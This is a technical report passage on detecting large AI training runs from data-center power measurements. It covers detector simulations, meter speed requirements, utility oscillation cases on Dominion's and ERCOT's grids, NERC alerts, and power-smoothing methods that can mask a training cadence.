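In one simulated trace, the training cadence stayed at 0.9 Hz, and the best path followed it throughout. In another, the cadence wandered with a standard deviation of 0.4 Hz. The path followed it across most of the band and missed only part of a brief excursion near the middle of the trace. An inference trace also has a best path, but that path only links chance fluctuations. In the published example, it scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, so the detector correctly raised no alarm. For a path that stays at one frequency, a score of 0.73 means the cells along it typically have 2.1 times the median power, and 0.91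 means 2.5 times.

### Detection rates and the assumed cadence

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on 200 traces with a main training run and 200 without one at each amount of wander. They set the threshold so that at most two of the 200 inference traces exceeded it. The detector caught every training trace up to a wander of 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A wander of 1.5 Hz is extreme because it is as large as the fastest cadence in the model.

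Tests for a fixed frequency did much worse. One, which compared the highest peak in the band with the median of the spectrum, caught 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% at a wander of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Another, which works only if the cycle keeps exact time for the whole five minutes, never caught more than 3%, because the 10% random variation in step length defeated it even without wandering.

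The researchers also built an approximately optimal test that uses the exact average spectra of both kinds of simulated site. It detected every training trace at every amount of wandering. The few runs the path detector missed were therefore detectable in principle, at least in the simulation.

The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, because two false alarms in 200 traces are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3 to 3.6%. At a real site, an inspector would have to set the threshold again using data from periods known to be free of large training runs.

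The assumed cadence is a bigger uncertainty. By the earlier estimate, Llama 3's steps repeated at about 0.16 Hz, below the searched band. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) also assumes slower steps than Ko and Zhu do. Its typical step lasts 3 seconds, and its cadences range from 0.13 to 1 Hz. About 40% of its modeled jobs fall below 0.3 Hz, and only about one in six are above 0.5 Hz, where Ko and Zhu's range begins.

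Neither range rests on much evidence. Ko and Zhu relied on published descriptions of an oscillation near 1 Hz, and Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues on one 152-second rack trace, which they digitized from the study by Choukse and colleagues. A slow run would leave weaker lines at multiples of its step rate, some inside the searched band, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. An inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame would contain fewer than three of Llama 3's steps, too few to measure their rate well.

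A small bench experiment could not show whether the simulation is realistic. When the researchers trained a model on a single A100, the GPU drew about 370 watts, and the training cadence changed that by only a few watts because a single GPU never waits for others. They plan to measure a real multi-GPU run with an external meter. Public recordings could serve instead, but a participant quoted in *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026), a record of questions from a webinar for grid engineers, remarks that very few public waveforms come from actual facilities.

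### The slowest meter that works

The inspector chooses the meter, so Kimpson and colleagues looked for the least demanding one that still detects training. The answer depends mostly on the averaging formula given earlier, |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|, which falls to zero when the averaging window τ equals one full cycle, at f = 1/τ. For 1.7 Hz, the highest frequency searched, that window is 0.59 seconds. A longer window therefore erases some frequency inside the band, and a one-second window erases 1 Hz, the middle of the band.

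| Averaging window | Swing left at 0.5 Hz | Swing left at 1 Hz | Swing left at 1.5 Hz | Training detected, at 20 readings a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | more than 99% | 98% | 96% | about 90% or more |
| 0.25 seconds | 97% | 90% | 78% | about 90% or more |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% | 32% |

A one-second average hides the 30 MW swing in the 100 MW run described earlier. Wherever a one-second window starts, it contains 0.7 seconds at 100 MW and 0.3 seconds at 70 MW, so every reading is 91 MW. If the cadence slows to 0.9 Hz, the window no longer contains exactly one cycle, but the readings still vary only between 90 and 93.3 MW.

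A half-second window works even though it removes 70% of the swing at 1.5 Hz, because the meter noise in these simulations is low enough that a weakened line can still stand out. Kimpson and colleagues set that noise at about 0.5% of the average reading. In the searched band, the random fluctuations of simulated inference had about 10,000 times the spectral power of the meter noise, so an inspector needs a fast meter more than a precise one.

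The number of readings per second also limits which cadences a meter can show correctly. By the Nyquist rule, two readings a second are enough only for cadences below 1 Hz. A faster cadence appears at a false frequency, 2 Hz minus the real one, so a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz. Detection stayed near 100% at two readings a second because the false line was still inside the band the detector searches.

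With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Most of the loss occurs because cadences between 0.7 and 1.3 Hz, which make up 60% of the simulated range, then appear below 0.3 Hz, outside the band.

The minimum is therefore two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter lets false frequencies through. Many meters filter out fast variation to prevent this aliasing, and a meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need 3.4 readings a second to cover the band up to 1.7 Hz. An engineer at the webinar suggested leaving a margin by trusting only frequencies up to a quarter of the reporting rate, which would require about seven readings a second. Chatterjee agreed that the frequencies of interest should be well below the Nyquist limit.

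A synchrophasor unit, which reports at least 30 times a second, easily meets that standard. Webinar participants also discussed units that use 6 to 12 cycles of the mains voltage per report. At 60 Hz, that takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, well within the half-second limit. In a simulation by Chatterjee and colleagues, a synchrophasor unit detected an oversized swing at 1 Hz but missed one at 20 Hz. This weakness at high frequencies matters little for a typical training cadence.

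Detection also depends on the swing reaching the meter. Kimpson and colleagues simulated electrical equipment placed between the chips and the meter to suppress a narrow range of frequencies. Halving the swing near the cadence made almost no difference, but removing 90% or more of it around 1 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45 and 63%. Energy storage big enough to flatten the load would leave no swing to detect.

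### Combining a day of readings

A training run usually lasts much longer than one five-minute window, so the inspector can combine many windows. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference windows and find the share, p, that scored at least as high. They start a running product at 1 and multiply it by 1/(2√p) after each window. An alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000.

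An average inference window has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71, so the product tends to shrink when there is no large training run. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. Two such windows in a row bring it to 1,250, which is enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes. Across 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the rule raised three false alarms in total, compared with about three a day when each window is judged on its own at a 1% false-alarm rate.

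When operators disguised their training runs, the rule detected at least 87% of them within a day. The most successful disguise required 93% more computing to train a small model equally well.

The rule's low false-alarm rate depends on windows being independent when the site is not training. A permitted job that resembles training all day would raise the score in window after window, and the product of the scores would soon pass 1,000. The same kind of persistent error limited the repeated tests on single GPUs.

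### Comparing several substations

A utility that supplies several data centers can also check whether their loads rise and fall together. *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues at Michigan State, 2026) gives three reasons they might. An operator can run one job across several sites, disturbances can spread between nearby sites through the grid, and hot weather can raise cooling demand at all of them at once. Grid planners care because shared swings add up. For three equal sites with a correlation of 0.4 between each pair, the combined load varies 34% more than if the sites were independent.

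The group's Synchronization Index measures this shared movement using the utility's routine monitoring (SCADA) data. Chaudhary and colleagues take one power reading a second from each substation and subtract the average of the last 30 seconds, which removes slow changes such as the daily curve. They divide the result by each site's normal variation so that a large site doesn't dominate. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of sites over the latest 30 readings and arrange the results in a matrix.

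The eigenvalues of that matrix, λ₁ to λ_N, divide the total variation of N sites among N separate patterns of movement. The index is the share that belongs to the strongest pattern:

SI = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N).

The index equals 1/N when the sites are independent and 1 when they are all perfectly correlated. If every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, it equals (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The strongest pattern also gives each site's share of the movement.

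| Three sites, A, B and C | Eigenvalues | Index | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | No strongest pattern |
| Every pair correlated at 0.4 | 1.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | One third each |
| A and B correlated at 0.8, C independent | 1.8, 1, 0.2 | 0.60 | One half, one half, zero |
| All in lockstep | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | One third each |

The index can be the same whether all three sites take part or only two, but the shares distinguish these cases. Neither number shows whether the sites move in the same direction. If A and B had a correlation of −0.8, so that one usually rose as the other fell, the index and the shares would be the same as at +0.8, although the swings would largely cancel. This may matter because *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) describes power swings that change from moving together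 to moving in opposite directions within tens of seconds.

The alarm depends on how high the index is and how long it stays there. Each second, the method subtracts 0.566 from the index and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1. If the total starts at zero, an index of 0.77 would trigger the alarm in five seconds, while an index of 0.60 would take half a minute.

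### The test on a grid simulator

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a real-time simulator of the New England grid. They connected three simulated AI data centers of 200 to 250 MW at separate points and recorded 800 seconds. The sites' training phases were loosely linked, so they only sometimes moved together.

The method did not perform well. It flagged 52.0% of the windows labelled as synchronized and 20.8% of the others. Only 102 of the 770 windows had the label, so about 139 of its 192 flags were false. It detected 5 of the 13 episodes. The eight it missed lasted only 3 to 8 seconds and generally had a lower index.

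Detection was difficult partly because all three sites had a simulated 20-second cooling cycle. The cycle helped raise the median index in normal windows to 0.52, well above the 0.33 expected for independent sites. Chance correlations in a window of only 30 readings would also raise the index.

A randomly chosen synchronized window had a higher index than a randomly chosen normal one 85.1% of the time, a better separation than the index's alarm rates suggest. But Chaudhary and colleagues labelled a window as synchronized when at least one pair of sites had a correlation stronger than 0.60 in the same matrix they used to compute the index. The 85.1% therefore measures how well two summaries of one matrix agree. It does not show how often the index recognizes a shared job, although the simulation could have shown this.

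The group's other detector avoids this weakness because Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes*, set the strength of the link between the sites in advance and used it as the correct answer. Their detector calculates the three pairwise correlations between the sites from 20 readings a second, and a small neural network decides whether the sites are linked. The program runs on a cheap computer that a utility could install in a substation.

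| Observation window | Accuracy | Chance that a linked window outscores an independent one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 seconds | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| 15 seconds | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| 30 seconds | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| 60 seconds | 76.8% | 84.2% |

Always answering "linked" would have been right 66.7% of the time, and even a full minute of data improved on that by only ten percentage points. More readings per second would not help much, because fluctuations in the simulated loads persist for about five seconds, which leaves only about 12 independent observations per minute.

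The researchers derive the formula Φ(c√T) for the last column, where T is the window in seconds, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is 0.14 in their data. The formula matches the longer windows fairly well but predicts only 60% at 3.2 seconds. If it also holds for windows longer than a minute, the sites would have to stay linked for about 140 seconds to reach 95%.

A neural network that used the raw power readings was 74.5% accurate on new windows from the simulation run it was trained on. On other runs its accuracy fell to 34%, no better than guessing among three levels of linkage, because it had memorized particular waveforms. The detector based on correlations kept its accuracy on new runs.

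These tests measure whether power draw at sites running training rises and falls together. None of them included a site serving users, so an inspector cannot assume that a shared pattern means training. A training run confined to one site would also leave no shared pattern, even if that site's power draw had a strong rhythm.

### What one reading a second can show

The simulated training in Chaudhary and colleagues' test repeated its steps only 0.3 times a second, below 0.5 Hz, the highest frequency that one-second SCADA data can capture. If the steps repeated about once a second, one-second averages would remove most of the power swing, and instantaneous readings would show it at a false frequency.

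Power draw at two sites running the same job could still appear to rise and fall together at that false frequency, but only if the utility reads both meters at nearly the same moment. If the power swings at 0.9 Hz, a delay of 0.28 seconds between readings is a quarter of a cycle, which reduces the correlation between two smooth swings to zero. SCADA clocks may not be accurate enough to rule out such delays. *High-Resolution, Time-Synchronized Grid Monitoring Devices* (Silverstein and Follum, 2020) notes that these systems usually stamp readings with the transmission owner's local time.

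Slower shared events are much easier to record. Chaudhary and colleagues expect synchronized episodes to last 10 to 30 seconds and attribute them to gradient exchange. That explanation is doubtful because a whole training step in their simulation lasts 3.3 seconds, and a typical exchange takes about 0.55 seconds in the load model by Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues. An episode of 10 to 30 seconds must therefore cover several steps or have another cause.

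Checkpoints are a better candidate. In the load model, a training run saves its state about every 20 minutes. Each save takes 30 seconds to three minutes, during which the computers' power falls to 40% of its usual busy level. When a job spans several sites, the sites all start and save together. A one-minute save would appear in about 60 SCADA readings at each site, so a delay of a fraction of a second between meters would hardly matter.

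Many SCADA systems are slower than the tests assume. Silverstein and Follum give 4 to 6 seconds between readings for traditional systems, although SP Energy Networks (2016) describes one reading a second in Britain. At one reading every five seconds, a ten-second episode produces only two readings, and the 30 readings used for each value of the index cover two and a half minutes. A one-minute save would still produce about 12 readings, so the utility could notice that several sites paused together but could not measure their training cadence.

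## What utilities and outside observers have recorded at real sites

Utilities have recorded regular power swings at real data centers, some at rates close to those expected of training. These recordings are better evidence than any simulation that such swings can reach a meter on the grid. They are much weaker evidence of which workload caused the swings, because the published recordings don't include a confirmed account of what the chips were doing. No known field test has recorded power at both sites known to be training and sites known to be serving, then measured how well an observer could tell them apart.

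### A 100 MW data center on Dominion Energy's grid

In July 2025, Dominion Energy, a utility based in Virginia, lost a transmission line in an area with many data centers. Operators then noticed that the power on another line was swinging by 10 to 15 MW. That line's overload alarm, set at 90% of its limit, went on and off because successive SCADA readings fell at different points in the swing. The operators suspected that the outage had made the grid unstable, because it had left the area with a single supply path and Dominion had already seen data center electronics become unstable on a weakened grid.

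Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, used synchrophasor data from four substations, reduced to 30 readings a second, to trace the swings to one 100 MW data center. They concluded that the swings were part of its normal operation. The spectrum of the power on the affected line had peaks at 0.40 Hz and at multiples of that frequency, so the power did not rise and fall smoothly. Active power, which does the useful work, swung much more than reactive power, which flows back and forth without being consumed. Earlier voltage control problems on Dominion's grid had usually involved reactive power too.

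To find the source, the researchers compared how strongly each line took part in the swing at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 Hz. Of the data center's two grid connections, Load 2 took part strongly and Load 1 not at all. The two normally share the site's demand equally, but the site had temporarily moved Load 1's demand to Load 2 that month.

The line feeding the area swung just as strongly as Load 2, so the strength of the swings could not show which was the source. The researchers examined the timing between power and voltage at both places. A data center's power electronics control the current they draw, so a change in its power causes a change in voltage. The timing at Load 2 matched that pattern at the first two frequencies, which identified Load 2 as the source.

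They then found that the swings had begun before the outage, which had only redirected the data center's power onto the line that the operators were watching. A record of the whole day showed similar swings on the line before the outage began at about 18:05, and the pattern at Load 2 did not change when it began. The outage seemed to have set off the data center's swings because they had paused shortly beforehand.

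The swings also faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation, they divided among several transformers and lines. The generators at the nearest power plant on the same voltage level (700 MW) showed no relevant response. An observer a few substations away might therefore have missed a cycle that was obvious at the site's own connection.

### A year of changing frequencies

Mishra and colleagues next looked at Load 2's current since the site was connected in June 2024. They used coarser readings because a year of data at 30 readings a second was too much to process. The current moved among several patterns, each lasting at least several days.

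| Main frequency | Length of one cycle | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 Hz | 1.4 seconds | Mid-June to early September 2024, and never again |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 seconds | Nearly a year after the site's connection |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 seconds | The most common pattern over the year |

The 0.2 Hz pattern also changed. Its frequency varied continuously in December 2024 but was steady in 2025, and the researchers could not tell whether the patterns in the two periods had the same cause.

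All of this fits training. The cycles last about as long as training steps might. The five-second cycle here, for example, is close to Llama 3's estimated six-second steps. A new model or batch size would change the cycle length, and a pause in the swings could be a checkpoint or a failed job.

But the paper does not identify the workload. Its introduction discusses AI training as a general cause of power swings but does not say that this site was used for training. Mishra and colleagues consider talking to data center customers valuable but impractical on a large scale, and they report no customer's explanation of the cycle. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a later review of 160 documents, calls the swings "workload duty cycling", which goes further than Dominion's evidence.

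The 0.7 Hz pattern has other possible explanations. It appeared only in the site's first three months, when the operator might well have been running test programs on new equipment. Batch inference that keeps a fixed number of requests running can also produce a regular pattern, as Wang and colleagues found on single servers. The pattern could also come from a cooling or power control that switches on and off every few seconds, which the utility's measurements alone might not distinguish from computing.

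The record is unlabeled, but it is still a useful check on the simulated detector for facility meters. The detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which covers the site's 0.7 and 0.4 Hz patterns. The most common pattern has its main line at 0.2 Hz, below that band, although some multiples of 0.2 Hz fall inside it. The frequency wandered in December 2024, which supports looking for a moving line. The swings were fairly small, at 10 to 15% of the site's rated power, while Ko and Zhu assume a 30% drop for a training run. The difference could be due to spare capacity, other loads on the site, or equipment that absorbed part of the swing.

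Because the cycles are slow, a routine monitoring system would be more useful than one would expect from the usual figure of 1 Hz. One reading a second is enough to follow a 0.4 Hz cycle, and a one-second average preserves 76% of its swing. With one reading every five seconds, however, a steady 0.2 Hz cycle would not show in the data, because every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle.

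### Oscillations that come from power equipment

Some data center oscillations come from power equipment rather than the computing workload. In another case on Dominion's grid, power oscillated at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz for about two hours. According to Cheerla, synchrophasor data showed that an existing oscillation of 10 to 11 Hz gradually lost its damping (its tendency to die away) until it sustained itself. The facility's owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery-backed units that bridge outages.

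Cheerla lists the trigger as a voltage sag that came from outside the facility once a second. An observer who expects training near 1 Hz could easily mistake such a sag for the facility's training cadence, since it recurred at that rate on a grid with many data centers.

The Texas oscillation of about 23 Hz also seems to have come from electrical equipment. It occurred at the cryptocurrency mine where a synchrophasor unit misreported the oscillation as 7.5 Hz. In *Reliability Issues Observed with Large-Loads*, a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, Yazdanpanah reports that the load's telemetry had already shown swings of about 40 MW on July 24, 2024, three months before the synchrophasor recording. In *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads*, Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2026) found that the oscillation began when the site's demand reached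 about 320 MW and subsided as demand fell.

That dependence on demand suggests a feedback loop in the power electronics rather than a training job. Such a loop can be stable at low power and unstable above some level, whereas a training job should keep its cadence whether it uses a quarter of a site or all of it. Fan and colleagues built a model of such a loop, and their detailed simulation closely matched the fault recorder's data. The match makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. According to Yazdanpanah's account, the modeling used typical values where data were missing and assumed details of the site's transformers.

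| Where | Frequency | Likely cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, 100 MW data center | 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 Hz | The site's own load cycle, workload unknown | A year of synchrophasor data |
| Dominion, another case | 14.7 to 14.8 Hz | Input stage of UPS units | Confirmation from the owner |
| Texas, cryptocurrency mine | About 23 Hz | Feedback involving power electronics | Dependence on demand, and a matching simulation |
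| Inside a Meta facility, 2017 | 49 and 71 Hz | Resonance between server power supplies and the site's wiring | Measurements at the switchboard and racks |

Frequency separates these cases only roughly. The oscillations traced to equipment were all faster than the expected training cadence, but the ranges overlap. *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) lists another Dominion event that ran from 1 to 11 Hz, without giving its cause. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) attributes oscillations from large loads to both AI training and backup power equipment.

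Dominion's investigation suggests better tests than frequency alone. An oscillation that depends on the state of the grid should change when a nearby line goes out, and one that depends on the power level should come and go with demand. A cycle that continues for days regardless of either is more likely to come from the site's own operation, which could be training, regular batch inference or another cyclic load.

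### What synchrophasor units miss

A synchrophasor unit estimates the size and timing of the main component of the voltage and current waveforms, but does not report the waveforms themselves. In North America, that component repeats 60 times a second. If a load's power swings at a frequency F, the waveforms also contain components at 60 − F and 60 + F Hz. The 49 and 71 Hz components in Meta's facility are consistent with an 11 Hz power swing.

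The unit filters out frequencies far from 60 Hz, which limits the swings it can measure. A 1 Hz power swing from training produces components at 59 and 61 Hz, which pass through almost unchanged. A 20 Hz swing produces components at 40 and 80 Hz, which the filter weakens. When Chatterjee and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated such a swing using a standard filter and 60 reports a second, only about a fifth of it remained in the unit's output.

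Laboratory tests of a commercial unit showed a similar pattern. The unit preserved a 5 Hz swing completely. At 60 reports a second, it lost 9% of an 8 Hz swing and between 72% and nearly all of a 27 Hz swing, depending on the filter. At 30 reports a second, swings of 15 and 27 Hz did not appear at all.

Synchrophasor units can follow the slow part of a training cycle but miss much of the 5 to 30 Hz ripple that Krajacic and colleagues describe during the cycle's high-power phase. A utility that saw only the slow cycle would lack this possible second sign of training.

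There is also a small risk that the reports will show a false cadence. At 30 reports a second, a 29 Hz swing that the filter did not fully remove would appear at 1 Hz. The filter should remove nearly all of it, as it did at 27 Hz in the laboratory, but in Texas about half of a 23 Hz swing got through and appeared at the wrong frequency. An inspector could check a narrow spectral line against a recorder that keeps the full waveform before treating it as a sign of training.

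However, a steady oscillation may never be large enough to trigger such a recorder, and continuous recording produces unwieldy amounts of data. In a Dominion trial that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, waveforms from 66 substations came to about 3.9 terabytes a day, and moving one day's data took several hours even over fast links. Newer systems analyze the waveform at the substation and send only the frequency, size and duration of any oscillation, which might be all an inspector needs to spot a cadence.

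### Sudden drops

Large drops in power are easier to record than small swings, and repeated drops can be a sign that a site is running one big training job. But utility records show that data centers also disconnect from the grid to protect themselves, which makes this sign harder to use. After a single fault in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load switched to backup power. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW did so.

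It may be impossible to tell the cause of a drop in load from the grid side. Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center Load Reductions*, prove this for a simple model in which the computers need the same power whatever the voltage. If a site's current falls by 20%, either a fifth of the equipment has switched to backup supply while the rest works as before, or all of it is still connected and doing 20% less work. Once the transients have died away, the voltage and current at the grid connection are identical in both cases.

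The first fraction of a second of a power drop can show whether protection equipment or a change in computing caused it. Protection equipment cuts the current abruptly, while a change in computing is slowed by the energy stored in power supplies. Cheerla puts the fastest change that computing can cause in a whole facility's power draw at roughly 50 milliseconds. Seeing the difference requires a fast recorder and a drop that is large compared with the measurement noise.

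The current a site still draws after the drop may also help distinguish a disconnection from a fall in computing. In simulations by Alalem Albustami and colleagues, a site that had moved its whole load off the grid still drew a small current, more than 99% of it reactive, because its input filters stayed connected. After a fall in computing, the reactive share was 28 to 45%. Partial disconnections gave shares of 14 and 40%, so the reactive share identifies a disconnection only when the whole site leaves the grid.

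The circumstances of a drop in load may be more informative than its electrical details. Protective switching is fairly rare and follows a voltage disturbance that other instruments nearby will also have recorded. Cheerla counts 32 events of at least 100 MW across ERCOT's grid since January 2023. Llama 3's training run had between eight and nine interruptions a day. If a site loses most of its load several times a day with no disturbance on the grid, its protection equipment is probably not the cause.

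Simultaneous drops at several sites are even weaker evidence of a shared job. In the 2026 event, the first sites to switch over reduced the load on the grid, which raised its voltage and caused more sites to switch. Their loads fell together even though their computing was not connected. In other events, some facilities returned in under a minute, about as long as a checkpoint might take. The Synchronization Index would detect such shared movement but not identify its cause.

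### The recordings that utilities may soon have

Records will probably improve. On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's large grids, issued its most serious kind of alert about computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) cites sudden load reductions and significant oscillations as the reasons. Both can develop within seconds and leave operators little time to respond.

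NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the alert itself, lists seven actions. Three of them matter for telling training from serving:

- Transmission owners should install recorders at computing sites, or get access to existing ones. These should record continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one when a disturbance triggers them.
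- Planners should collect information on what each facility will be used for, with traditional computing, AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as examples. A mixed site may give percentages and separate technical data for each use.
- Planners should also treat a switch to a significantly different use as a change that calls for new studies. The example is a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training facility.

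Companies that received the alert had to acknowledge it and report on their progress by August 3, but the actions themselves are not mandatory, and there is no penalty for not taking them. NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for computing loads on October 26, according to Cheerla, but they are not yet enforceable.

The missing field test requires sites with both a declared use and a continuous recording. A utility with several such sites could fit a classifier to some and test it on the others. The alert leaves the sampling rate and storage length to be decided for each facility, so the utility would have to choose suitable settings. Taking two readings a second, the minimum in the simulations of facility meters, should be easy.

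The labels would be less reliable than the recordings because they would come from the operators, and a site can change its work through software alone, far faster than a planner would update a form. Zhang and Rose name changeable software as one reason large loads are hard to define. The data would also probably stay confidential, so a utility might learn to recognize training long before researchers or foreign inspectors could check its method.

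### Hourly and 15-minute data

Billing meters are far too slow to show a training cadence. Even Dominion's slow 0.2 Hz pattern goes through 180 cycles in a 15-minute billing interval. The meters show only the level of demand and how it changes over the day and week.

According to Mughees and colleagues, training resembles a large and relatively firm industrial load at hourly resolution. Ordinary data centers also have flat demand. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to many independent tasks whose fluctuations average out, and the U.S. Department of Energy describes regular data centers as having relatively constant demand. Flat demand may therefore come from a training run or from a building full of web servers and databases.

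Serving is also hard to identify because its daily curve can be as shallow as the one at Ant Group, and extra cooling on hot afternoons could produce a shallow curve at any site.

A strong daily and weekly cycle is somewhat more informative. A site with this pattern is unlikely to be filled by one long training run, because such a run does not follow office hours. The site could still be running training jobs, since Vercellino and colleagues' simulated site with many short jobs followed its researchers' working day.

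Shorter metering intervals mainly make interruptions easier to detect. The 17-minute outage in the earlier example lowered an hourly average by about 23%, but it would lower at least one 15-minute reading by 45 to 80%, depending on when it starts. Several such dips a day would be hard to explain by users' habits, though backup generator tests and maintenance could cause a few.

The Dominion site also shows that a single meter can mislead. In July 2025, the operator moved demand from one grid connection (Load 1) to the other (Load 2). Readings from Load 1 alone would have looked like a data center shutting down, and readings from Load 2 alone like one doubling in size. An analyst needs data from every feed to a site before drawing conclusions from its power profile.

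### Observers without access to utility data

An observer without a meter at the site has to rely on its heat, its effect on the surrounding grid, or published totals. Each can indicate that the site is active, but there is little physical reason to expect them to distinguish training from inference.

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a thermal satellite image may show that a site's cooling equipment is working, and a series of images may show the site growing. But each image captures only one moment, and the same average power produces the same heat whether the chips are training or running inference. The cooling system would also smooth out the regular power swings of training. If power fell by 30 MW for 0.3 seconds, the missing 9 megajoules of heat would change the temperature of 100 tonnes of cooling water by only about 0.02°C. Images from many days and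 nights might reveal a daily cycle, if the analyst could separate a change of perhaps 20% in the site's heat from the effects of weather.

A sensor in a household socket measures voltage and grid frequency many times a second, which is fast enough in principle to detect the cadence of training, but the signal is small. A site might connect to the grid at a point with a short-circuit strength of 5,000 megavolt-amperes (a measure of how well the grid holds its voltage steady), where resistance makes up a tenth of the grid's impedance. A 15 MW swing there would change the voltage by about 0.1 × 15 / 5,000, or 0.03%. At a 120-volt socket that is less than 0.04 volts, and an appliance switching on in the same house can easily cause a bigger change.

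Averaging over a long period or over many homes could reveal a regular signal that faint. The Dominion case suggests the homes would have to be close to the site, since the swings spread out and weakened within a few substations. The sensors might also detect voltage waveform distortion, but that is a sign of power electronics in general and would do little to distinguish training sites from serving sites, which use much the same power supplies.

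Grid frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid, so a distant sensor can record it, but one site hardly affects it. After the 3,800 MW loss in July 2026, frequency in the eastern half of North America rose to 60.092 Hz. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes a spike across the same grid after a loss of roughly 3,000 MW, probably in the same event. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, a 15 MW change would move the frequency by about 0.0004 Hz, and generator inertia would further reduce the effect of a rapid swing. Cheerla notes that wide-area monitoring can detect large losses of load, which is much easier than following a cadence.

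Published load figures are even coarser, because grid operators generally report totals for whole zones at intervals of minutes or hours. In a zone that uses 10,000 MW, a 100 MW data center is 1% of demand, and a change in the weather can easily hide its daily curve. The figures might show a very large campus starting up or shutting down. To learn what such a campus runs, an outside observer would need readings from its own grid connection, taken several times more often than any public totals.

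## Power smoothing, mixed sites and workloads that blur the difference

A meter at a site's grid connection can record the regular power swings of training only if they reach it. Operators increasingly smooth those swings because utilities have begun to limit how much a large load may oscillate. A training run that barely met most of these limits would still produce a cycle that a good meter could detect, but some published smoothing methods remove almost all of it. Some workloads, such as reinforcement learning, combine training with inference and match neither pattern well.

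### How operators smooth training power

One way to smooth power draw is for software to give GPUs extra calculations while they wait for one another. Nobody uses the results, but the work keeps power high. Choukse and colleagues built such a program, Firefly, which reads each GPU's activity every millisecond and runs matrix multiplications when activity falls. It could raise power to 100% of the chip's rating and slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a version that reacts in about 5 milliseconds.

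Meta also considered starting the extra work only when power dipped, but its power monitoring was too slow and the training software would have needed large changes. Its program instead runs all the time and backs off when it starts to delay training. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, the program can draw nearly 800 watts on each GB200 chip and slows training by less than 3%. On a training cluster that spanned a whole data center region, it removed the power pulses completely. This is the strongest published evidence that a large site can train without a visible cadence in its power draw.

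The GPU can also keep its own power up. On NVIDIA's GB200, an operator can set how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum level, and how long the chip stays at that level after its work stops. When Choukse and colleagues simulated the highest minimum, 90% of rated power, on their production trace, energy use rose by 10.5%. Power can still move between 90% and brief peaks of at least 110%, so a 100 MW job could not meet a 10 MW limit on variation with this feature alone.

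The feature also wears out with use. Oracle, which promotes its own software as an alternative, says it lasts one to two years. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA engineers, consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. If Oracle's figure is right, operators may turn the feature on only where a utility requires it, and the cadence of similar runs could be visible at one site and faint at another.

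Storage wastes much less energy because it charges during the dips and discharges during the peaks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies with capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. When NVIDIA measured a rack training a language model, the new supplies cut the rack's peak grid demand by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation.

Capacitors of this size smooth fast cycles better than slow ones. Suppose a 1,200-watt chip's power drops by 30% for three tenths of each training step. Keeping its supply steady takes about 76 joules if a step lasts one second, slightly more than the capacitors hold. It takes about 450 joules if a step lasts six seconds, as Llama 3's probably did, so most of the power swing in that slower cycle would still reach the grid. Batteries can cover longer dips. The rack battery system in *EasyRider* spreads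 an 80% drop in rack power over tens of seconds, so the grid sees a gradual change.

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPU, because storage big enough to cover the start and end of a job would be expensive and rarely used. When a job ends, NVIDIA's system keeps the GPUs drawing power for a while in case the work resumes, then reduces it gradually. Smoothing can therefore soften a big job's sudden starts and stops as well as the regular power swings while it runs.

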